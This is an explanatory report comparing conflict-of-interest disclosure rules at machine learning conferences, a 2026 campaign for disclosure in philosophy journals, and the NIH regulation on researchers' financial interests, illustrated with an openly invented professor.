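Several machine learning conferences publish conflict-of-interest rules to keep colleagues, relatives and collaborators from reviewing one another's papers, not to inform readers. The 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and the 2026 Conference on Machine Learning and Systems (MLSys) each have such rules, both titled *Conflicts of Interest*. ICML's equivalent document is based on one that NeurIPS wrote for its 2024 meeting.

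These rules address money only indirectly. MLSys counts a shared grant as a collaboration, which identifies two people who have worked together but does not disclose who paid them. UAI defines a conflict more broadly, as a personal interest in seeing a paper accepted or rejected for reasons beyond its merit. A reviewer with shares in the company under study would surely have a conflict, but UAI's automatic matching relies on institutions and named individuals, so it would miss the shares and the reviewer would have to report them. ICML goes further in its separate rules on peer-review ethics, under which authors declare financial conflicts to the program chairs.

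| Conference | Financial disclosure by authors | Who sees it | Sponsor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Required | Readers | Not requested |
| FAccT 2023 | Required | Readers | Required for five parts of the work |
| FAccT 2027 | Optional | Readers | Not requested |
| IEEE Security and Privacy 2027 | Required | Readers | Funder's specific role, in the 2024 policy |
| Financial Cryptography 2027 | Required | Readers | Any specific role |
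| ACL | Required where a tie may be a conflict | Organisers, in confidence | Not in the conflict clause |
| ICML 2026 | Required for financial conflicts | Program chairs and integrity chair | Not in the reviewing rules |
| UAI and MLSys 2026 | None in the reviewing rules | Not applicable | Not in the reviewing rules |

Where readers see a disclosure, they see it in the camera-ready version, after reviewers have judged the paper.

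### Disclosure and anonymous review

Like NeurIPS, other conferences delay disclosure to keep authors anonymous to reviewers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells authors to leave funding information out of the submission, and may reject a paper without review if it is not properly anonymous. ACM FAccT excludes the competing-interests section from submissions.

The Pymetrics audit shows how this can weaken review. Young and colleagues think the anonymous version probably contained some clues to the authors' ties to the company, since the paper described a cooperative audit under a contract with it. But the reviewers could not see that half the authors worked there, and FAccT did not then require full funding disclosures at the review stage. If the reviewers had known all the ties, they might still have accepted the paper, but they would have had a stronger reason to ask why the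 audit tested only the criteria that Pymetrics had chosen.

Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) wrote *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* for the Computing Research Association, a North American body. Their working group, which included a researcher from Meta, set out four possible policies on authors' financial interests. A conference could ban papers whose authors have certain interests, require disclosure at submission, require it in the final paper, or leave disclosure to the authors. The group asked each conference to pick its own approach and to tell authors clearly what it prohibits and what they have to disclose.

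The reluctance to ban papers with conflicts of interest reflects two competing aims. Cranor and colleagues do not want peer review to endorse biased papers that serve a company's profits more than science. They also want the public to know how technology works and how people have tested it, and a ban would exclude papers by company employees, who are often the ones who can explain the company's products. Some conflicts are also less serious than they look, for instance if the component under evaluation is open source and the company's competitors use it too.

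Requiring disclosure at submission would let conferences keep these papers while giving someone time to question them. Cranor and colleagues concede that if reviewers are to judge whether a conflict disqualifies a paper, it may be impossible to hide the author or the author's organisation from them. They suggest that some conferences may accept this loss of anonymity. Others could have separate people assess the disclosures.

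Telling reviewers about a tie without naming the author would work better for some papers than for others. An audit usually has to name the product it tests, so telling reviewers that some of the authors worked for the maker would reveal one employer but not who wrote the paper. For a paper on a general training method, naming a small foundation could identify the laboratory, even though the foundation may have no stake in the result. It would make sense to tell reviewers about a tie only when the paper evaluates a product of the company concerned or of a competitor.

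Conferences can already collect disclosures without putting them in the manuscript. In 2022 ACM FAccT asked authors to disclose, on the submission form, funding that directly supported the research. The anonymous paper omitted this information. Cranor and colleagues report that PLOS ONE, a general scientific journal, also takes financial disclosures with the submission but outside the manuscript. Program chairs who received such disclosures could look for an additional reviewer or ask the authors for a harder test without telling the existing reviewers who the authors were.

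Someone would have to be responsible for acting on the form. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a research ethics committee, but it checks papers that reviewers flag, and reviewers cannot flag a financial tie they do not know about. Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate ethics committee for flagged papers at other conferences. That committee would miss the same cases unless the chairs passed the disclosures on.

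The symposium also publishes a short review with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors receive a draft of the review on acceptance, before they have to disclose their financial interests in the camera-ready version. The committee can therefore recommend a product evaluation without knowing that the product's maker employs the evaluators. If the chairs collected disclosures at submission and gave them to the committee after acceptance, reviewing would stay anonymous and the published review could mention such ties.

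## The 2026 campaign for disclosure in philosophy journals

Philosophers increasingly have ties to the AI companies whose products they write about, through consulting, fellowships and company-funded research centres. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor of UC Irvine and Craig Callender of UC San Diego published an open letter calling on philosophy journals to make authors disclose these ties. O'Connor had already co-authored Bak-Coleman's study of the problem in technology research.

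O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, published on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. About 170 people had signed by then. The journal *Science* covered the campaign, with comments from several philosophers. O'Connor told *Science* that the last five years had brought "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy", according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

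### What the letter asks for

Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* quotes at length the campaign's main proposal, which is that every philosophy journal should require authors to disclose potential conflicts that "would reasonably appear to relate to their research". The examples of financial conflicts are paid employment or consultancy, research funding, and personal investments in relevant companies. The examples of non-financial conflicts are current or former professional affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

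This goes further than the NeurIPS rule. If Hanna Weiss and her fictional co-authors turned their chatbot study into a philosophy paper, Priya Raman would have to declare her shares in Marlowe AI, Daniel Osei his 2022 internship there, and Tomás Vidal his wife's job at Kestrel AI. NeurIPS does not clearly require any of these disclosures.

The letter also calls for "retroactive disclosures" and mentions both correction and retraction as responses to a failure to disclose. Its main critic, the philosopher Victor Kumar, objects in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026) that researchers who wrote older papers broke no rule in force when they submitted them, and that a failure to disclose may warrant only a correction. He is probably right about retraction, since hiding a consultancy does not make an author's argument unsound. The journal *Philosophy of Science* usually reserves retraction for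 articles too flawed to rely on and for offences such as plagiarism, according to Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*.

### Rules that journals already had

Several philosophy journals already had written disclosure rules, although O'Connor and Callender describe the field's disclosure norms as "basically non-existent", which may be fair as a description of habits. By late 2024, *Philosophy of Science* required authors to disclose all research funding from the past 36 months that came with restrictions on its use, even if it had not supported the submitted paper. It also asked them to disclose unrestricted funds and any relationships that might reasonably seem relevant. Anonymous reviewers could not see this information, but editors could see it during review and so could act on a tie before publication. Most of the computing conferences that publish disclosures collect them too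 late for that.

The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* requires authors to disclose potential conflicts, "financial or otherwise", but its *Publication Ethics and Policies* tells them, as NeurIPS does, to withhold their funding sources until acceptance to keep review anonymous. Under Conatus' *Publication ethics*, every manuscript must end with a declaration, even if the authors have nothing to declare. The Journal of Philosophy's *Memo to Authors* (2024) contains no disclosure rule. The journal uses triple-blind review, which normally hides the author's name from the editors as well, so a declaration at submission would probably have to go to the managing editor alone.

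Journals are a sensible target for the campaign. In the sciences, they were the main reason that academics began to disclose conflicts publicly, according to an article from the American Association of University Professors. Even there the practice spread slowly, and a 2001 study found that only 16% of general science and medical journals had conflict-of-interest policies. *Scientists call on journals to disclose authors' conflicts of interest*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes an open letter asking for such policies, which more than two dozen scientists, including two former editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sent to some 200 journals.

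### The argument from tobacco

By the mid-twentieth century it was clear that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but tobacco companies protected their sales for decades by influencing research. O'Connor and Callender argue that the makers of fossil fuels, agrochemicals, drugs and sugar used much the same techniques. Many of these break no academic rule, so researchers may not notice them. In one, called industrial selection, a company gets the literature it wants by choosing whom to fund. For example, a soda company can fund honest research on exercise, and a social media company can fund honest research on how users, rather than platforms, spread misinformation.

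In the early 2000s some universities stopped accepting tobacco money, some journals stopped reviewing tobacco-funded papers, and leading medical journals tightened their disclosure rules. Philosophy had little private money at the time, and it did not develop similar rules even after the Koch, Mellon and Templeton foundations began to fund philosophical work. O'Connor and Callender say that the AI industry has a stake in the results of AI ethics and that some people fear it has captured the field, but they do not claim that it has.

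Their examples support disclosure less well than they might seem to. Readers can learn from a funding statement that a soda company paid for the exercise study, but the study may be entirely correct. The distortion comes from the research on soda that nobody funded, which would not appear in any published paper's funding statement.

The need for disclosure is also less obvious in philosophy than in science, because readers can check an argument on the page but cannot check how a scientist handled the data. Kumar, the letter's main critic, imagines a reader who finds an argument sound but rejects its conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic. He still thinks that philosophers should disclose. An author with an industry tie may neglect an important question, dismiss a strong objection in a few sentences, or draw a stronger conclusion than the argument supports, and readers may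 not notice.

### Whether a few friendly papers matter

Kumar accepts that philosophers with ties to the AI industry have a conflict of interest, but denies that it is significant. He says the "vast majority" of work in AI ethics is negative, and lists topics such as algorithmic bias, surveillance, manipulation, unemployment and the loss of human skills. He thinks a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew this literature and keep it from being even more one-sided.

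Callender replied in the comments on Daily Nous that the tobacco strategy works even when biased research is in the minority. Most of the money for the research linking tobacco to lung cancer came from public and non-profit sources. He said the physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others had a massive effect on public denial of climate change. Industry-funded articles had an outsized influence because people cited them in Congress, local commissions and the media.

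The small share of industry-funded papers does not show that they are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 100 papers on some question have industry funding. Someone who reads five of the 100 at random has a 58% chance of missing all ten. But a legislative committee that invites one witness from each side gives the ten papers' side half of its time.

Callender's examples are weaker evidence that it will happen in AI ethics. Both are famous because the campaigns succeeded, and he offers no comparison with industries that funded a minority of the research and achieved little. In both cases there was also strong scientific evidence that the minority was wrong. No such evidence settles whether a world without work could be meaningful, so philosophers who side with the industry on such questions might be right.

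Companies can also promote philosophers they have never paid, whom a disclosure rule would not cover. Kumar, who has taken no industry money, has argued that language models can enhance human thinking and that critics exaggerate the models' environmental harms. Another commenter, Marc Champagne, predicted that many would "do the apologetics for free". Even when authors are paid, a note at the end of an article helps a legislative committee only if someone mentions it at the hearing.

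### Other pressures on philosophers

Kumar replied to Callender that the point about numbers was secondary to his main claim, which was that professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than industry money does, and in the opposite direction. He argued that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and that grants go to people who find ethical problems. He added that language models make academics' jobs harder and threaten their status, and cited the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

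Kumar also points to the Mellon Foundation, a large funder of the humanities, which decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He thinks Mellon funding should lower a paper's credibility, just as Google funding would, but that most academics share the foundation's politics and would not see a problem.

Neither side offers measurements; Kumar, for example, gives no acceptance rates for papers that praise or criticise AI. A 2026 inquiry into whether scholars subordinate their work to political goals provides some evidence on his broader charge of "ideological capture". According to Weinberg (2026), in *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy*, the philosophers Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen found the discipline "generally healthy" in most respects relevant to the inquiry. They assessed philosophy as a whole, so Kumar could still be right about AI ethics.

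Even if career incentives do more harm than company ties, that is a poor reason to leave company ties undisclosed. Academic readers already know that nearly every academic needs publications and grants, but they cannot guess which authors consult for an AI company. The letter's proposal also covers foundation grants, as Kumar acknowledges, so authors would have to declare money from the Mellon Foundation too. Kumar himself discloses a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the Templeton Foundation at the end of his essay. He doubts that disclosures will have much effect, which experiments could test.

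### Travel, beliefs and relationships

Patrick Lin, a philosopher in California with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the burden of complying. He complained that the US National Science Foundation's forms require a separate entry for every collaboration and affiliation. He also doubted that authors who received only travel expenses from a conference should have to declare them. He said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over the previous 20 years.

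O'Connor replied that the burden was no reason to leave possible attempts at influence hidden, and that California professors already had to disclose privately funded travel. Lin disagreed because, as he understood it, the rule covered only employees who make decisions for the university and trips that are part of a research grant. Callender recalled that drug companies used to send doctors on trips to the Bahamas and Paris. He said he would be suspicious of AI ethics conferences if they were lavish, undemanding, held in Hawaii and closed to anyone who had ever advocated regulating AI. Ciurria (2025), writing about donations to philosophy, cites evidence that even pens and notepads with a drug's name on them can bias doctors.

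Lin knew of no academic discipline that treated travel support as a possible conflict of interest in itself, as journalists do. Machine learning has written rules that do, since NeurIPS and the IEEE security symposium both ask authors to declare it. Philosophy journals could copy the NeurIPS limits on relevance and time, so that Lin would not have to reconstruct 20 years of trips.

Lin also asked why the same reasoning would not require authors to disclose their religion, party or voting record. O'Connor answered that companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product, and push the research systematically in one direction. Lin said that religious organisations and political parties could do the same. He pointed out that the disclosure policy of *Science*, which the letter cites as a model, covers personal beliefs related to a paper's topic.

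The letter's list does not include beliefs, and there are good reasons to leave them out. Unlike a consultancy, a belief has no payer or date that someone can check, and a philosophy paper often makes its author's beliefs plain anyway. Lin feared that governments or members of the public could use published disclosures against authors, and a list of political or religious affiliations would be especially easy to misuse.

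Whether authors should disclose personal relationships is harder to decide. Kumar thinks the letter's clause about relationships with company employees is too broad. But a philosopher whose husband works for OpenAI has a larger stake in the company than one who gave a single paid lecture there, though the husband may not want to be mentioned in a journal article. Authors could report such relationships to the editor in confidence, much as conferences collect information about relatives to assign reviewers. One commenter suggested that journals could release the information to readers on request.

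Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposed a public register of interests, which authors could update over time and refer to in their papers. This would save authors from repeating the same list, and readers could see ties that began after a paper appeared. Nobody answered a question about what researchers should do if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement with a company.

### Whether refusal comes next

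Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, called disclosure at the end of an article "innocuous". He was more concerned by O'Connor and Callender's remark that disclosure was probably not the last step philosophy would need. Their historical examples included journals that refused to review industry-funded papers, and he asked whether they wanted the same in philosophy.

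Callender replied, "We're just advocating for transparency, not disassociation." He personally supported cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco and public health, but said there were many options between transparency and cutting ties. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money only after a special review. Kumar then asked, without getting an answer in the thread, whether Callender thought AI companies were less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why he would stop at transparency.

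Kumar argues in his essay that nobody who objects to researchers working for Philip Morris would be satisfied with an endnote: "You want them to stop." He suspects that many signatories consider AI as harmful as tobacco or oil. He worries that they might therefore support bans on industry-funded authors, or even on people with close friends at AI companies, and use disclosures to decide whom to shun. The letter's closing paragraph adds to his concern because it says that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure".

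Callender's assurance covers what he and O'Connor want, but it cannot bind the other signatories or the journals. Still, the comparison with tobacco mainly concerns how companies influence research, so it does not by itself imply a ban. Someone can believe that AI companies use similar methods without believing that their products are as deadly, although O'Connor's remark to Lin about dangerous products makes those two beliefs harder to separate.

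Kumar cites the open letter demanding the retraction of Rebecca Tuvel's article on transracialism in the journal *Hypatia* as evidence that philosophers punish unpopular views. The journal did not retract the article. Talia Bettcher and Jennifer Saul, responding to Fine and Rosen in *Major Threats to the Health of Philosophy, Real and Imagined* (2026), complain about the attention given to "papers that *didn't* after all get retracted". Still, a failed campaign for retraction can be unpleasant for the author and may deter others. Journals could reduce this risk by stating that a declared tie will not count against a submission.

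### The journals' response

As of December 2026, no philosophy journal appears to have announced a new disclosure rule in response to the letter. The clearest sign of interest came in July, when a commenter on Daily Nous wrote on behalf of *The Journal of Philosophy* that its editors would consider the letter before submissions reopened. The journal had stopped taking new papers in January to clear a backlog and planned to reopen on August 17. The posts about journals that Daily Nous had listed by December 1 mention no new disclosure rule at any journal, although a journal could have changed its instructions without announcing it.

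Journals have acted faster on the use of AI in writing than on disclosure. In August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article largely written by an AI, as an experiment, and decided within the month to prohibit AI-authored content. Editors from that journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Mind*, *Ethics* and several others plan to meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss a coordinated policy on the use of AI tools in writing and reviewing papers. The announcement, *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026), does not mention authors' ties to the companies that make those tools.

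## The NIH regulation on financial conflicts of interest

Most conference and journal rules require nothing more once an author has declared a tie. Under the American regulation on research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), however, researchers report their outside interests to their university, which must decide whether those interests threaten the research, act if they do, and tell NIH what it has done. The regulation also covers research funded by the other agencies of the Public Health Service, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to which NIH belongs. Hospitals, companies and foreign institutions that receive this funding have the same duties as universities.

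### The 1995 rule and its revision

HHS issued the first version of the regulation in 1995. Researchers had to report significant financial interests to their university, which had to manage, reduce or eliminate any conflict it found. According to HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), which announced the revised rule, shares counted if they were worth more than $10,000 or made up more than 5% of a company. Payments counted if the researcher expected more than $10,000 over the next twelve months. These were separate tests, so someone with $9,000 in fees from a large company and $9,000 of its shares had nothing to report. A university that found a conflict had to tell NIH only that the conflict existed and had been dealt with.

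Ties to industry became more common over the following years. HHS cited figures showing that funding for biomedical research grew from $37.1 billion in 1994 to $94.3 billion in 2003, when industry supplied 57% of it. In two surveys, the share of academic researchers with industry relationships was 28% in 1996 and 52.8% in 2007.

In January 2008 the HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, reported that NIH knew very little about the conflicts it was supposed to oversee. NIH did not know how many conflicts universities had reported in fiscal years 2004 to 2006, what kinds of interest were involved, or how universities were managing them. Many of its institutes relied mainly on the universities' own assurances, as the trade magazine MM&M reported, and NIH resisted a recommendation to collect details.

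A critic of closer federal review, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, supported NIH's position, arguing that only people who know the study and the researcher's exact role in it, such as senior colleagues on a university committee, can judge a conflict. The point about expertise is fair, but a university also wants to keep its grants and its successful professors, which gives it a secondary interest of its own in finding no problem.

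A second audit, in November 2009, found weaknesses in how universities identified, managed and monitored conflicts. Pink Sheet's *Conflicts of Interest By Academics Should Be Better Policed By NIH* (2009) described growing pressure on the agency. Congress instructed HHS to strengthen the rule. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told Congress that the revision would close the "Nemeroff loophole", named after a psychiatrist whose case became a scandal. When a researcher moves a grant to a new employer, the final text lets NIH require that employer to enforce corrective measures.

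Some commenters on the proposed revision objected that nobody had shown how much financial conflicts distorted NIH-funded research. HHS acknowledged the limits of the evidence but replied that the rule had always been "proactive rather than reactive to specific evidence of bias", and that the public needed to have confidence in the research. Others feared that the rule would discourage useful work with companies. HHS answered that it wanted to make such relationships more transparent, not to prevent them.

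The revised rule appeared in August 2011, and institutions had until August 24, 2012, to comply. HHS halved the main threshold and required universities to send NIH much more detail. It also made the university, rather than the researcher, responsible for deciding whether an interest was relevant to a project. HHS had proposed that universities post their researchers' conflicts online, but the final rule was weaker and lets them answer written requests instead.

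### The regulation in late 2026

The regulation appears unchanged as of early December 2026. The part on grants is 42 CFR (Code of Federal Regulations) part 50, subpart F. The government's online version, eCFR's *Policies of General Applicability*, shows the text as of June 8, 2026. The thresholds match those in the 2018 edition of the CFR's *Promoting Objectivity in Research*, and amendments in 2016 and 2024 seem only to have updated references to other federal rules.

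A parallel rule, 45 CFR part 94, covers research done under government contract. eCFR's *Responsible Prospective Contractors*, current to August 7, 2026, has the same definitions, thresholds and deadlines as the rule for grants. The main difference is that, to enforce the rule, the government can order a contractor to stop work, whereas it would suspend a grant.

A pending proposal from the White House Office of Management and Budget could affect the penalties. Issued in June 2026, it would rewrite the general rules for federal grants, modifying 56 sections and adding four (Cobb, 2026). It does not appear to alter the conflict-of-interest regulation itself, but that regulation relies on the general rules for attaching conditions to an NIH grant or suspending it. The proposal was blocked only until December 11, according to a newsletter for medical imaging researchers (The Academy, 2026).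 In November AIBS, an association of biologists, joined 70 other organizations in asking Congress to stop it (AIBS, 2026). NIH is also taking suggestions until December 8 on how to reduce paperwork for the researchers it funds.

### Who reports, and when

The duty to report falls on every "investigator", meaning the project's leader and anyone else responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research, whatever their title. A doctoral student who chooses the test questions for a study of chatbots probably counts, but an assistant who runs them from a script probably does not. HHS tells universities to consider each person's role and how independently they work. NIH staff who visited universities under the old rule found that this definition was one of the most common sources of mistakes. Universities were also unsure what to do about people who joined a project after it had begun.

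Consultants and collaborators at other institutions can be investigators too. If another institution does part of the work, a written agreement must state which institution's policy its staff will follow. Every investigator must complete training before starting the research and at least every four years afterwards.

Investigators must report their interests by the time they apply for funding. They must update the report at least once a year during the grant, and within 30 days of discovering a new interest or acquiring one, for example through purchase, marriage or inheritance.

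### What counts as a significant financial interest

Investigators report interests that reasonably appear related to their professional responsibilities at the university, which can include teaching and committee work as well as research. They therefore do not have to decide whether an interest relates to a particular grant. The same rule covers the interests of a spouse and dependent children.

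For a company listed on a stock exchange, the investigator adds the payments of the previous twelve months to the current value of any shares. The total is significant if it exceeds $5,000. For an unlisted company, payments count if they exceed $5,000, but any shares or stock options count whatever they are worth. Patents and copyrights count once they produce income.

Investigators must also report trips that someone else paid for, including each trip's purpose, sponsor, destination and duration. The regulation sets no minimum value for travel. It exempts trips paid for by American government agencies, universities, teaching hospitals, medical centers and research institutes attached to universities.

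The regulation exempts some common interests, including salary and royalties from the researcher's own university, and mutual funds or retirement accounts whose investments the researcher does not control. It also exempts lecture fees paid by American universities and government bodies. The 1995 rule exempted lecture fees paid by any non-profit organisation, but the current one does not, so a $6,000 fee from an AI charity is now reportable.

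### A worked example

Suppose Hanna Weiss, the invented professor from earlier sections, applies to NIH for a grant to test whether chatbots give patients safe advice. Her salary from Marlowe AI, where she works one day a week, is well above the $5,000 threshold, so it clearly counts. Her smaller ties better illustrate how the thresholds work.

In the past twelve months Tern Cloud, a listed company, has paid Weiss $4,000 for talks. She also owns $3,000 of its shares. Neither amount exceeds $5,000 alone, but the $7,000 total does, so she has a significant financial interest in Tern Cloud. These amounts would not have counted as a significant financial interest under the 1995 rule.

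Weiss then advises Heron AI, an unlisted start-up that makes a chatbot for patients. It pays her no cash but gives her options to buy 500 shares. She must report the options even though their value is unknown and they may end up worthless. If she receives them after the project has begun, she has 30 days to do so. The rule is sensible because a small stake in a start-up can become very valuable, and a favourable study could raise its value.

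Under the same rule, if Heron AI went public and Weiss's options were worth $3,000, they would fall below the threshold for listed companies. She would then no longer have a significant interest unless Heron had also paid her more than $2,000 that year.

| Weiss's tie | Significant financial interest? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 in fees from Tern Cloud, no shares | No | Below $5,000 |
| $4,000 in fees and $3,000 of shares, both Tern Cloud | Yes | $7,000 in total |
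| $4,000 in fees from Tern Cloud, $3,000 of shares in another listed company | No | Each company has its own total |
| $4,000 in fees from Heron AI, no options | No | Unlisted, but no equity and below $5,000 |
| 500 options in Heron AI, no fees | Yes | Any equity in an unlisted company |
| Her husband's $6,000 of Tern Cloud shares | Yes | Spouse's interests count |
| $80,000 of Tern Cloud credits for her laboratory | Probably not | Support for the group, not pay or equity for Weiss |

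The last row matters a great deal in AI research, where donated computing may be worth more than any consulting fee. NIH would probably still learn of the credits, because its separate policy on "other support" requires investigators to disclose all resources for their research, including gifts in kind (HHS Office of Inspector General, *Opportunities Exist To Strengthen NIH Grantees' Oversight*, 2022). But NIH uses that information to check that it is not paying for the same work twice and that researchers have not promised more time than they have, not to assess whether the donor might influence the findings.

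### The university's two decisions

A university official reviews the reported interests and first decides whether each is related to the funded project. An interest is related if the research could affect its value or the finances of the company concerned. The official may consult the researcher when deciding this.

In the second decision, the official considers how the interest could affect the research, rather than the reverse. An interest is a financial conflict of interest (FCOI) if it could "directly and significantly" affect how the researcher designs, conducts or reports the study. The official does not have to decide whether it has done so.

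Weiss's options in Heron AI are clearly related to a study that includes Heron's chatbot, and they are probably an FCOI because she decides which answers count as unsafe. Tern Cloud is a less clear case because it rents out processors and does not make chatbots, so an official could reasonably decide that the study would barely affect it. If Heron AI were one of Tern's largest customers, another official might decide differently. The regulation does not define how large an effect must be to count as significant, so universities can reach different answers on similar facts.

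The university must make both decisions before it spends any of the grant. If a new interest or a new investigator appears later, it has 60 days to make them.

### Managing the conflict

Every FCOI requires a management plan, which the university must monitor until the project ends. The regulation gives seven examples of what a plan might contain:

- public disclosure of the conflict, for instance in talks and papers
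- disclosure to the people who take part in the study
- an independent monitor with the power to protect the research from bias
- changes to the research plan
- new duties for the researcher, or removal from all or part of the project
- reduction or elimination of the interest, for instance by selling shares
- an end to the relationship that creates the conflict

These measures range from a sentence in a paper to the loss of a job. The regulation does not rank them or specify which to use for which conflicts, so a university could in principle require only public disclosure for a large shareholding. Weiss may be unable to sell her options, because options in an unlisted company seldom have a buyer. The university could ask her to give them up, or let her keep them on condition that a colleague with no stake in any chatbot company writes the scoring rules and that doctors score the answers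 without knowing which chatbot gave them. The second plan would protect the results better than disclosure, because it limits what Weiss can influence.

### Reports to NIH and the public

The university reports each FCOI to NIH before it spends the grant money. The report names the researcher and the company, gives the nature and approximate value of the interest, and explains why it conflicts with the research. It also describes the management plan, the researcher's role in the project and how the university will check compliance. The university updates the report every year. If it eliminates the conflict before spending any of the grant, it does not have to report the conflict.

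Within NIH, a staff member checks that the report is complete, and then an official who knows the scientific program judges whether the plan looks reasonable. NIH recommends that the official finish within 30 days, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019).

The public can learn less. A university must either publish its FCOIs on a website or answer a written request within five business days. It must give the researcher's name, title and role, the company, and the nature and approximate value of the interest. The value can be given as a range, such as $5,000 to $9,999, and above $100,000 the ranges are $50,000 wide. The university does not have to publish the management plan, so a reader could learn that Weiss holds options in Heron AI but not whether she scored its chatbot's answers.

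This public record covers only the project's leader and others the university has named as senior or key personnel, and it omits any interest the university judged unrelated or harmless. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important decisions, those in which an official found no conflict.

### Late discoveries and penalties

A university must complete a retrospective review within 120 days of finding that a researcher failed to report an interest that is an FCOI, that its own staff failed to review one, or that someone ignored the management plan for one. The university must determine whether the conflict biased any research done during the noncompliance, and record the review's methods, the documents it read and who sat on the panel. If it finds bias, it must promptly tell NIH, describe the damage and say whether the project can be saved.

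None of the conferences discussed earlier requires this kind of retrospective check of the experiments. However, the university investigates its own research, and the regulation does not require an outsider on the panel, which weakens the check. Bias is also hard to find afterwards, especially when it affects a defensible choice, such as using a lenient definition of unsafe advice.

Universities must have sanctions for employees who break the rules. NIH can inspect a university's records at any time. It can also attach conditions to a grant, refuse to cover costs, withhold further awards, or suspend or terminate the funding. If a university failed to manage or report a researcher's conflict in clinical research on the safety or effectiveness of a drug, medical device or treatment, it must require the researcher to disclose the conflict in every public presentation of the results and to request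 an addendum to earlier ones.

The heaviest known penalties came under other laws. One institution paid $6.6 million in settlements under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money, after its researchers failed to disclose Chinese government grants. The HHS Office of Inspector General also describes a researcher convicted on charges that included lying to NIH about Chinese funding. Both cases concerned undisclosed research support from a foreign government rather than consulting fees or company shares.

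### Comparison with the NeurIPS statement

| Feature | NeurIPS statement | NIH regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Every accepted paper | Projects funded by NIH or its sister agencies |
| Minimum amount | None | $5,000 for payments and listed shares; none for unlisted shares or travel |
| Period | 36 months before submission | 12 months for payments; current holdings; updates during the grant |
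| Family | Not covered | Spouse and dependent children |
| Donated computing | Covered | Probably not, if it goes to the laboratory |
| Value of the tie | Not requested | Reported to NIH in ranges, if the tie is an FCOI |
| Who reviews it | Nobody in particular | University official, then NIH staff |
| Duty to act | None | Management plan for every FCOI |
| Disclosure in the paper | Required | Only if a plan or penalty requires it |
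| Penalty | None specified | Employer's sanctions; loss of funding |

NeurIPS requires broader disclosure than the NIH does, because it sets no minimum amount and covers a longer period. A relevant consultancy that paid $50,000 and ended 18 months ago would have to appear in a NeurIPS paper, but not in an NIH applicant's report to the university. That omission is hard to justify, because a researcher may still feel grateful to a recent client or hope to work for it again.

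NIH is better at catching changes, because investigators must keep reporting for as long as the grant lasts, which is often several years.

The larger difference is that NeurIPS leaves readers to work out how much a disclosed tie matters, whereas the NIH regulation gives that job to an official who can see the amount, question the researcher and change the study before it begins. But readers of the resulting paper may not see the tie unless the journal has its own disclosure rule. They would otherwise have to search the university's website or write to the university, and few are likely to do that just to read a paper. Using both systems together would work better than using either alone.

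### What the regulation leaves out

The regulation's most obvious gap is research that NIH and its sister agencies do not fund. A university laboratory that tests chatbots with money from a company or a charitable foundation has no duties under the regulation, even if its findings affect patients. Universities may apply similar rules to all their research, and the National Science Foundation has requirements for its own grants. But much of the research on AI safety comes from companies that receive no federal research money, and none of these rules apply to them.

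The regulation also covers only the interests of individual researchers and their families, not those of the university. Suppose Weiss's university owned 10% of Heron AI because the company began in one of its laboratories. University officials would have to review her 500 options but not the university's own, much larger stake. They might find it awkward to impose a strict plan on a study that could raise the value of that stake.

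The regulation also doesn't cover non-financial interests, such as unpaid advisory work for an AI company or a close friendship with its founder. HHS accepted that such interests can influence science, but limited the regulation to financial ones because it saw a greater need for oversight there and because the underlying statute refers to financial conflicts. In 2019 the HHS Office of Inspector General noted that a working group advising NIH's director had recommended the year before that NIH consider covering unpaid interests that overlap with the funded research.

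HHS also rejected, as beyond the regulation's scope, a proposal to bar funded institutions from signing contracts that restrict what researchers may say or publish against a company's commercial interest. The regulation therefore has no equivalent of the sponsor-role statement that FAccT required in 2023. A university could fully manage the conflict created by Weiss's options while Heron AI still held a right to delay her paper.

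### What later audits found

In 2019 the HHS Office of Inspector General published its first review of NIH's oversight since the revision. NIH could now count the FCOIs that institutions reported, and there were 2,755 in fiscal year 2018, affecting 3% of NIH grants. Those grants received $1 billion that year, or roughly 4% of what NIH spent on outside research.

The 3% is far below the share of academic researchers with ties to industry in the 2007 survey, which was more than half. The figures are not directly comparable, since one counts grants and the other people, and many ties are too small to count or unrelated to the funded project. Still, the gap suggests that the 3% depends heavily on decisions universities make before they report to NIH. A low number could mean that most ties are harmless, that universities interpret "significantly" narrowly, or that researchers don't disclose all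 their ties.

The auditors also found that staff at three of NIH's institutes differed in how closely they reviewed the reports. NIH did not check, even occasionally, whether its staff reviewed reports accurately and consistently, but it agreed to start doing so periodically.

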